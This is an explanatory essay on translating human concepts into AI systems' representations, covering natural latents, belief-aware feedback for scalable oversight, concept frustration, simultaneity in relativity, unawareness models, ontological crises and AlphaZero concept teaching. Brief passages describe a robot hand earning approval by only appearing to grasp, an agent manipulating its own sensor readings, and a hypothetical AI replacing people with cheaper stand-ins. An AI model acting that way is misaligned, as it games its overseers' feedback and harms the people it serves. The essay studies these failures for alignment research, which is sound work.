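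If A is exactly redundant, Bob can compute it from X₁ and add it to his own model, so only one joint distribution is possible. If A has some randomness of its own, as when Alice's hidden bit differs from X and Y, many joint distributions are consistent with both models.

*Natural Latents: The Math* fills the gap with a convention. It treats a hidden variable as a rule for drawing a value at random given the observables. Each variable is then drawn independently of everything else given the observables, so A and B are connected only through them. The models themselves don't imply this way of combining them. For instance, if Alice and Bob had both seen the same newspaper, their real hidden variables might be more closely related.

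The bound on H(A | B) holds for any joint distribution that agrees with both Alice's model and Bob's. Its derivation takes m from Bob's model and r₁ and r₂ from Alice's.

The choice did matter under an earlier definition of redundancy, which required only that X₁ and X₂ give the same information about A. Suppose B includes the result of an unrelated fair coin toss, and A is the XOR of that toss with the first bit of X₁. Neither observable alone gives any information about A, so A counts as redundant under the earlier definition. But someone who knows B can work out the first bit of X₁ from A, so A may contain information about the observables that B lacks. The redrawing convention rules out such cases. The 2025 definition does too, because each observable leaves a full bit of uncertainty about A.

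Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a natural latent of the earlier stochastic kind exists, so does one of the newer deterministic kind with a comparable error. They posted a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy spent about 20 hours working through it, hoping to improve its bound, and found a fatal flaw in one of its steps, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step, but a year later they announced a new proof.

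### A linear translation that preserves mistakes

In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, but sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. In those cases, their approval was evidence that they liked grasping, not what the robot had done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback by modelling what people believe they are seeing.

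They describe each behaviour s by a list λ(s) of numbers, one for each feature a person cares about, such as how far the hand really grasps the ball. A second list, ε(o), gives how strongly the person believes each feature to be present on seeing the observation o. If w lists how much the person values each feature, the behaviour is worth w · λ(s), but the person's feedback is w · ε(o). An AI system has corresponding lists λ̂(s) and ε̂(o) in its own features, for instance its activations. A linear ontology translation is a linear map Ψ that satisfies

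Ψ λ̂(s) = λ(s) for every behaviour s,

and it is belief-compatible if it also satisfies

Ψ ε̂(o) = ε(o) for every observation o.

The first condition is ordinary recoverability with a linear g. The second requires the same g to map the AI's model of a person's mistaken beliefs to those beliefs.

Suppose that such a map exists and that every list λ̂(s) is a weighted sum of the lists ε̂(o). Then any weights on the AI's features that reproduce all of the person's feedback also give the right value for every behaviour.

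For the proof, let ŵ = Ψᵀw, where Ψᵀ is the transpose of Ψ. Then ŵ · ε̂(o) = w · Ψε̂(o) = w · ε(o), so these weights reproduce the feedback, and by the same calculation they give every behaviour its true value. If other weights also reproduce the feedback, their difference from ŵ gives zero when multiplied by any ε̂(o). It must then give zero for any weighted sum of these lists, including every λ̂(s). ∎

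Ψ only needs to exist, so researchers don't have to find it. They would train a linear readout on ε̂ to predict the feedback and then apply the same readout to λ̂.

Lang and Forré describe a person who judges computer code and overlooks a security flaw in one program. Suppose, with invented scores, that the person gives this program 1 because it seems valid, and gives −4 to an otherwise similar program in which they notice a flaw. The flaw must be worth −5, so the first program is actually worth −4 as well. If the person never noticed a flaw in any program, no weighted sum of their beliefs would include a flaw, and their feedback would be consistent with any value for flaws, even a positive one.

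The belief condition is the hard part because ε̂ must fail to detect the flaw whenever the person does, while a capable AI system might detect it at once. Lang and Forré suggest instructing a model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, since a model that imitates people's answers may still represent the truth internally. For early research, they suggest avoiding the problem by choosing tasks in which the observation doesn't contain the information the person is missing, so the AI system can extract no more from it than the person can.

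Lang and Forré's evidence for a linear map comes from studies that read human concepts linearly from activations. But the linear probes of Othello-GPT showed that how well this works depends on the choice of concept. A linear translation could work much better for a person who values the player's own discs than for one who values black discs. They leave approximate and non-linear translations, and any experiments, to future work.

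### Concepts that upset the relations among others

Even when each human concept can be translated separately, the relations among the concepts can still surprise people. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but lacks the concept of depth. Because the Earth is round, going down into the sea shortens both distances, if each is measured along a sphere at the traveller's depth.

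The formal condition compares directions in a network's activations. Let q₁ and q₂ be the directions that predict two known human concepts, and let d be the direction of a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of active features. The similarity of two directions u and v is

S(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv),

where the matrix F gives more weight to directions that affect the answer to some yes-or-no task. The three directions are frustrated if S(q₁, q₂) has a different sign from the product S(q₁, d) × S(q₂, d). In the traveller's case, all three relations are negative. The product of two negatives is positive, so the triple is frustrated.

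Parisini and colleagues call this a contradiction, but three quantities can all be negatively related to one another without inconsistency. The shares of a fixed budget that go to food, rent and travel may be an example.

The known concepts can pass the refinement test despite frustration. On a sphere of radius 1 − d, where d now stands for depth, the distances to the two poles always add up to π(1 − d), so anyone who knows both distances can calculate the depth. The traveller already knows both and lacks only the idea of combining them in this way.

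The main theoretical result gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the known concepts. It assumes that all the concepts are normally distributed and that the answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of them, plus noise, is positive. Let w and v be the weights on the known and hidden concepts, K the covariance matrix of the known concepts, and C the covariances between known and hidden ones. Let R be the covariance matrix of whatever the known concepts cannot predict about the hidden ones, and σ² the variance of the noise. Then

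accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √( φᵀKφ / (vᵀRv + σ²) ), where φ = w + K⁻¹Cv.

A hidden concept affects φ through its correlations with the known concepts, and it can reinforce or cancel their contribution. In one example, two known concepts have variance 1 and covariance −0.5, and there is one hidden concept. All three weights are 1, R is 1 and there is no noise.

| Covariances of the hidden concept with the two known ones | Frustrated? | Best accuracy (%) |
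|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | no | 75.0 |
| 0.25 and −0.25 | no | 75.6 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | yes | 64.8 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | yes | 81.3 |

So frustration can lower or raise accuracy. In 600 simulated datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of models restricted to known concepts, but according to the formula, that result depends on the weights and covariances they chose.

Their measure would also find no frustration in any of the 600 datasets if the networks were perfectly trained. For a single input, F is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where p is the probability that a separately trained network gives to "yes" and g is the direction in activation space that raises this probability fastest. Every similarity is then +1 or −1, depending on whether g gives the two directions the same sign, so no triple can be frustrated. Frustration appears only after averaging over inputs at which g points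 in different directions. In the 600 datasets, the ideal probability of "yes" depends on a single weighted sum of the activations, so its g always points the same way. The measure was higher in the datasets built to be frustrated, but this must reflect imperfections in the trained networks.

The simulated Earth is a better test because deciding whether a buried treasure lies within a fixed distance is a nonlinear task. Over 50 simulations of each geometry, the measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005), while ordinary similarity without the weighting by F did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12).

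Parisini and colleagues also tried two tasks with real data. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment were inversely related but the intensity of sentiment rose with both. The second was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the measured frustration between the first two concepts was lower when the researchers trained a model on all three than when they left out the third. The p-value was 0.049 each time, from ten rounds of training on overlapping data, so this is weak evidence that adding a missing concept reorganises how a model represents the others.

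## Simultaneity before and after relativity: comparing concepts without a shared state space

Alice and Bob could compare their hidden variables because both modelled the same observables. A new physical theory can change even the set of states that concepts sort into groups, as relativity did for simultaneity.

Suppose a railway carriage 300 metres long passes a platform at 0.6 of the speed of light, and a lamp flashes in the middle of the carriage. For a passenger, the light travels 150 metres each way and reaches both ends at once. For someone on the platform, the carriage is only 240 metres long, because moving objects are shorter in relativity, but the light still travels at its usual speed in both directions. The rear of the carriage moves towards the flash and the front moves away from it, so the light reaches the rear after 0.25 microseconds and the front after 1 microsecond. The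 arrivals are therefore simultaneous for the passenger but 0.75 microseconds apart for the person on the platform.

The passenger and the person on the platform use different frames of reference, which are systems for assigning times and places to events. If two events are simultaneous in one frame and a distance x apart, then in a frame moving at speed v along the line between them, their times differ by

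γvx/c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. Neither frame is more correct than the other.

The refinement test shows that the old concept of simultaneity left out the frame. Let a state be a pair of events together with a frame. The states (the two arrivals, carriage) and (the two arrivals, platform) contain the same events, but the events are simultaneous in the first state and not in the second. So simultaneity is a function of the events and the frame together, not of the events alone.

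Other concepts do depend on the events alone. The arrivals are 300 metres and 0 microseconds apart in the carriage's frame, and 375 metres and 0.75 microseconds apart in the platform's frame. Light travels 225 metres in 0.75 microseconds. Since 300² − 0² = 375² − 225², the squared distance between the events minus the squared distance light travels in the time between them is the same in both frames. This quantity also determines whether a light signal could have travelled from one event to the other.

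### Why simultaneity used to work

If the carriage moves at 30 metres per second, the arrivals are only about 10⁻¹³ seconds apart on the platform. Suppose people call two events simultaneous when they happen within a thousandth of a second of each other, and the time differences they encounter are spread evenly between zero and one second. For events 300 metres apart, two observers moving at 30 metres per second relative to each other will then disagree about only one pair in ten trillion.

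So the events almost determined simultaneity in the states people had encountered, just as in the training data the camera showed whether the diamond was there. This no longer holds at high speeds or over long distances. For one event on Earth and another near the closest star beyond the Sun, a relative speed of 30 metres per second between observers changes the time difference by about 13 seconds.

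Einstein (1905) began the kinematics of special relativity with a definition of simultaneity. In a later popular book, he wrote that the concept does not exist for a physicist until there is a way to find out whether it applies in an actual case. The 1905 method is to send a light signal from one clock to another and reflect it back. The clocks are synchronised if the distant clock's reading when the signal arrives is halfway between the first clock's readings at departure and return.

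The choice of "halfway" may be a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity* (1998) describes a long dispute over whether special relativity allows any other choice. If the clocks are 300 metres apart, the signal returns after 2 microseconds, and Einstein's rule puts the reflection at 1 microsecond. Someone who put it at 0.8 microseconds would have to say light travels faster on the way out than on the way back, but no measurement would contradict them. If such choices are allowed, the frame alone does not determine simultaneity, and the state has to include the convention too.

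### Linking two sets of states

For Newton, time was absolute, so a pair of events had a single time difference, and whether they were simultaneous depended only on the pair. In relativity, a pair of events has no time difference until we choose a frame. The two theories therefore have different state spaces, but the refinement test requires both concepts to be defined on the same one.

The same problem can arise between a person and an AI system. Let C be the person's concept on a state space Ω_H, and let F be a description on the AI system's state space Ω_A. The equation C(ω) = g(F(ω)) makes no sense unless C and F apply to the same ω. To compare them, we need a common space Ω and two maps, π_H from Ω onto Ω_H and π_A from Ω onto Ω_A. We can then pull both functions back to Ω and ask whether some g satisfies

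C(π_H(ω)) = g(F(π_A(ω))) at every ω in Ω.

We say that h in Ω_H and a in Ω_A are linked if some ω maps to both. By the recoverability theorem, C is recoverable from F if and only if C(h) = C(h′) whenever h is linked to a, h′ is linked to a′, and F(a) = F(a′). Recoverability therefore depends only on C, F and the links.

For simultaneity, each element of Ω is a pair of events together with a frame. The map to the relativistic space drops the frame, and the map to the Newtonian space gives each event its time and place in that frame. Each relativistic pair is therefore linked to many Newtonian pairs, some simultaneous and some not.

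Earlier comparisons did not have this problem because they started with a common space. For example, Russian and English speakers named the same colour chips.

### What happens without any restrictions

If we assume nothing about how the two spaces are related, we can let Ω be the full product Ω_H × Ω_A, which contains every pair (h, a). Then the only concepts recoverable from F are the constant ones, however detailed F is.

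To prove this, suppose C(h) = g(F(a)) for every h and every a. Choose one a and keep it fixed. Then C(h) equals g(F(a)) for every h, so C has the same value everywhere. Conversely, any constant concept is recoverable, because g can be the same constant. ∎

In the probabilistic version, if the person's state and the AI system's state are independent, F gives no information about C, so H(C | F) = H(C). This remaining uncertainty is zero only if C is constant with probability 1.

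Any useful answer therefore depends partly on the links we assume. Suppose the person distinguishes two states, "warm" and "cold", and the AI system distinguishes two, a and b. The table shows whether the person's concept can be recovered from the AI system's state.

| Links | Recoverable? | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| warm–a, cold–b | yes | a means warm, b means cold |
| warm–b, cold–a | yes | a means cold, b means warm |
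| warm–a, cold–a, cold–b | no | none, because a occurs with both |
| all four | no | none |

Seven sets of links give every state at least one partner. The concept is recoverable under two of them, with opposite readouts, and unrecoverable under the other five.

If we can choose the links freely, a concept can also pass too easily. Suppose F takes at least as many values as C, and both take finitely many. Assign a value of C to each value of F, using every value of C at least once. Then link h to a exactly when C(h) is the value assigned to F(a). Every state has at least one link, and C is recoverable from F. ∎

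So we need evidence for the links beyond the fact that they make the translation work. In the table, a thermometer that both the person and the AI system can read would provide it.

### Mass and incommensurability

In 1962 Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn both argued that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral vocabulary for comparing them. For Feyerabend, the meaning of a scientific term depends on the theory around it, so "mass" doesn't mean the same in Newton's physics as in Einstein's.

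Newtonian mass is the same in every frame, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Relativity has two quantities that could replace it, but each has only one of these properties. Suppose two lumps of clay, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram and each moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, collide head-on and stick together. Rest mass is the same in every frame, but it does not add up, because the new lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms. "Relativistic mass", an older term for energy divided by c², does add up, since each lump had 1.25 kilograms before the collision. But it depends on the frame, because in a frame moving with one of the lumps, that lump's relativistic mass is 1 kilogram.

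If we link Newton's mass to rest mass, whether two bodies have equal mass depends only on the bodies, but if we link it to relativistic mass, it also depends on the frame. At 30 metres per second the two quantities differ by only five parts in 10¹⁵, so the choice makes no practical difference at everyday speeds.

Two theories always have a common space, the full product of their state spaces, so incommensurability makes more sense as the claim that nothing settles which states to link. That claim seems too strong for Newton's and Einstein's theories, because followers of both can read the same clocks and balances and compare the readings each theory predicts. Even if reading an instrument requires some theory, a person can read a clock without first deciding whether time is absolute.

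### People who are unaware of a possibility

Economists faced a related problem when they tried to model people who have never thought of some possibility. Aumann's model, with one state space and a partition for each person, cannot represent such people. Suppose Ann does not know that an event E has happened. Then the block of her partition that contains the true state is not inside E. She has the same block at every state in it, so she doesn't know E at any of them. She therefore knows that she does not know E, which means she has at least considered it.

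Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single state space with a lattice of separate spaces, ordered by how much their vocabularies can express. Each space maps onto every less expressive space by dropping what that space's vocabulary cannot express.

For example, with three facts p, q and r, there are eight spaces, one for each set of facts that a person might have in mind. The richest has eight states and the poorest has one, and there are 27 states altogether. The event "r is true" consists of nine of these, spread over the four spaces that include r. Its negation, "r is false", consists of another nine. The remaining nine are in spaces that leave out r, so the negation of an event is smaller than its complement. The states that a person considers possible may lie in a poorer space than the true state. The person is then unaware of any event that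 cannot be described in that poorer space.

The main example is the sale of a firm worth 100 Taler. A possible innovation would raise its value by 10, and a possible lawsuit would lower it by 10. The buyer has thought only of the innovation, and the owner only of the lawsuit.

| Innovation? | Lawsuit? | Value | Value in the buyer's terms | Value in the owner's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 110 | 90 |
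| yes | no | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| no | yes | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| no | no | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The buyer does not know whether the innovation will happen, and the owner does not know whether the lawsuit will. At a price of 100, the buyer expects to get something worth 100 or 110, and the owner expects to give up something worth 90 or 100. Each has something to gain and, as far as they can conceive, nothing to lose. The buyer isn't suspicious of the owner's willingness to sell, because the buyer thinks the owner has not thought of the innovation and so values the firm at exactly 100. The owner reasons in the same way about the buyer. It is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, and each strictly prefers to trade.

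This cannot happen with a single state space if the true state is always among those that a person considers possible. Suppose it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade at 100. Then there is an event B, containing every state that either person considers possible at any state in B, throughout which both are willing. In this model, a buyer is willing only if the firm is worth at least 100 in every state the buyer considers possible, and these include the true one. So the firm is worth at least 100 throughout B. By the same reasoning about the owner, it is worth at most 100 throughout B. It is therefore worth exactly 100 in every state that either of them considers possible, and neither expects to gain. ∎

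The richest space in this example is the full product of the buyer's two states and the owner's two states. So, by the result about products, constants are the only concepts the buyer can express that are recoverable from the owner's description. Someone who had thought of both possibilities would have the join of the two descriptions and could work out the firm's value exactly.

Outside such examples, perhaps nobody can describe the richest space. The lattice also doesn't fit the change from Newton to Einstein. Heifetz and colleagues mention that scientists were unaware of gravity until Newton conceived it, and their maps represent that kind of change, in which a new idea is added to an old vocabulary. But no such map takes relativistic pairs of events to Newtonian ones. If one did, each relativistic pair would have a single time difference, and simultaneity would be a function of the events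 alone.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may refer to states that the new model lacks. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things an agent uses to model the world. For example, an agent may have to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the motion of atoms. A new quantum model may contain no atoms.

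The agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own sensor readings, which do not change with the model. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent's builders care about the world, and a reading is only a stand-in that the agent might manipulate, which was also the weakness of the camera in the vault.

De Blanc proposes finding a map φ from new states to old ones. The utility of a new state s is then U(φ(s)), where U is the utility function on old states. If the map is random, we average U over the old states it might give.

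The method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state changes, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the matrices of probabilities for moving between hidden states in the old and new models. Let A₀ and A₁ be the matrices of probabilities for the sensor readings in each state. De Blanc looks for φ and a second random map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, such that

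T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ,

and likewise with the two models exchanged. The first condition means that someone can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, predicting there, and translating back. De Blanc measures the total mismatch by relative entropy and searches for maps that make it as small as possible.

In one test, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells but finds that there are five. It can move left or right, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from ten runs of the search sends the new cells to the old ones as follows.

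| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new fifth cell gets utility 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still aims for the right end. This case is easy because the sensors show the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second of the four cells, the map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the new third cell about one half. "In the second cell" is therefore not recoverable from the new model, and these utilities are a compromise.

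The links in this example come from the sensors and motors, which de Blanc assumes stay the same. If the agent's actions and readings had no shared labels, a map that reversed the corridor would fit just as well and would send the agent to the left end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, so it doesn't solve the temperature example.

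### Will human concepts translate into an AI system's?

*Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* uses the name "ontology mismatch" for the problem of translating human concepts and values into the ontology of a neural network. (The post itself questions whether neural networks have ontologies at all.)

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the concepts of advanced AI systems to be very different from human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) considers what would follow if such a system contained no faithful translation of human concepts. Nobody could then give the system human values, or make it follow instructions as people meant them. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would use its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted this concept and needed fewer resources.

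Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. The more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is very long, so people would need great precision to specify it. The human concept would then be recoverable, but g would be hard to find. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps 10–20%.

In a reply to the post, Yudkowsky expects some overlap for concepts that help predict the natural world, such as electrons, but much less for concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. One example is "easy to understand", since an AI system might have nothing that corresponds to human effort. He regards human values as another.

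These concepts resemble simultaneity. Whether a proof is easy to understand depends on more than the proof, but it may be a function of the proof and the reader together. Another commenter points out that an AI system has to model what goes on inside people to predict them, so it has reason to represent their values. Representing those values would supply the missing part of the state, but, as the commenter acknowledges, it would not make the system share them.

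*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also predicts that everyday concepts will remain shared as AI systems improve, while theoretical ones will diverge. Its evidence is that physicists have replaced most of their fundamental concepts since ancient Greece, but people's concept of a dog has changed little.

Physics may also give us reason to doubt that a better theory always contains the concepts of a worse one. Stakenborg argues in *An ontology of representations* that physical theories do not reduce to one another cleanly. Even in simple cases, the newer theory yields only an approximation to the older one. In Galileo's theory, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory gravity weakens with height, by about 0.03% in the first kilometre.

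Stakenborg also argues that the limits connecting physical theories are often singular, meaning that something changes abruptly at the limit. Physicists often describe Newton's physics as the limit of relativity as the speed of light goes to infinity. At that limit, whether two events are simultaneous depends only on the events. But at any finite speed of light, two events can be simultaneous in one frame and not in another.

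This is less of a problem for the approximate concept that people used than for the exact one. For a fixed distance and a fixed range of speeds, the disagreement between frames shrinks smoothly towards zero as the speed of light increases. An AI system with better physics could therefore recover what people meant by "at the same time" in ordinary life, provided it knew which speeds and distances they had in mind.

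Stakenborg accepts that current AI systems share many concepts with people, and attributes this to their training on photographs and text produced by people. Such data can also supply links. When a person and a language model read the same prompt, the set of prompts is a common space, which is why earlier sections could test concepts on prompts directly. But this depends on how a system is trained, and Stakenborg expects that one trained only on, say, simulations of quantum mechanics could develop concepts with no human counterpart.

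Some people go further and hold that learning a language means acquiring its concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls this partly right. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take the opposite view in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently even where they seem to agree, so a model's notion of "sentiment" would probably not match the human one. They do not expect larger models to close the gap, since a system that surpasses people at a task may rely on ideas that nobody has had yet.

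They recommend inventing words for the new concepts. A long description in existing words might work, but people would have to repeat it every time they mentioned the concept, as if they had no word for "house". As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing its other parameters. One word made the model follow instructions about the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied.

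### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it had no training games in common with human players. But it used the same board and rules, which provide a common state space. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from the network's activations.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction. They looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

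They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for a v with few nonzero entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

so that the preferred plan has more of the concept throughout. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that a plan avoids.

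To keep only useful concepts, they tried teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether v was easier to build from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that pawn, the sacrifice would lose. A player who thinks only about where to put the bishop groups together two positions that a player following AlphaZero's plan must distinguish.

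Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. Schut and colleagues note that other fields may need new language for this kind of teaching, but in chess they could simply show examples.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
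| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the results for individual concepts imply at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than their figure suggests.

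The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for surprising moves. Training the earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept helped more than training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the researchers had no such comparison for the grandmasters. And with only about four test puzzles per concept, a grandmaster could choose AlphaZero's moves while using a somewhat different concept. Because both concepts apply to the same chess positions, researchers could check this by looking for positions where they lead to different moves.
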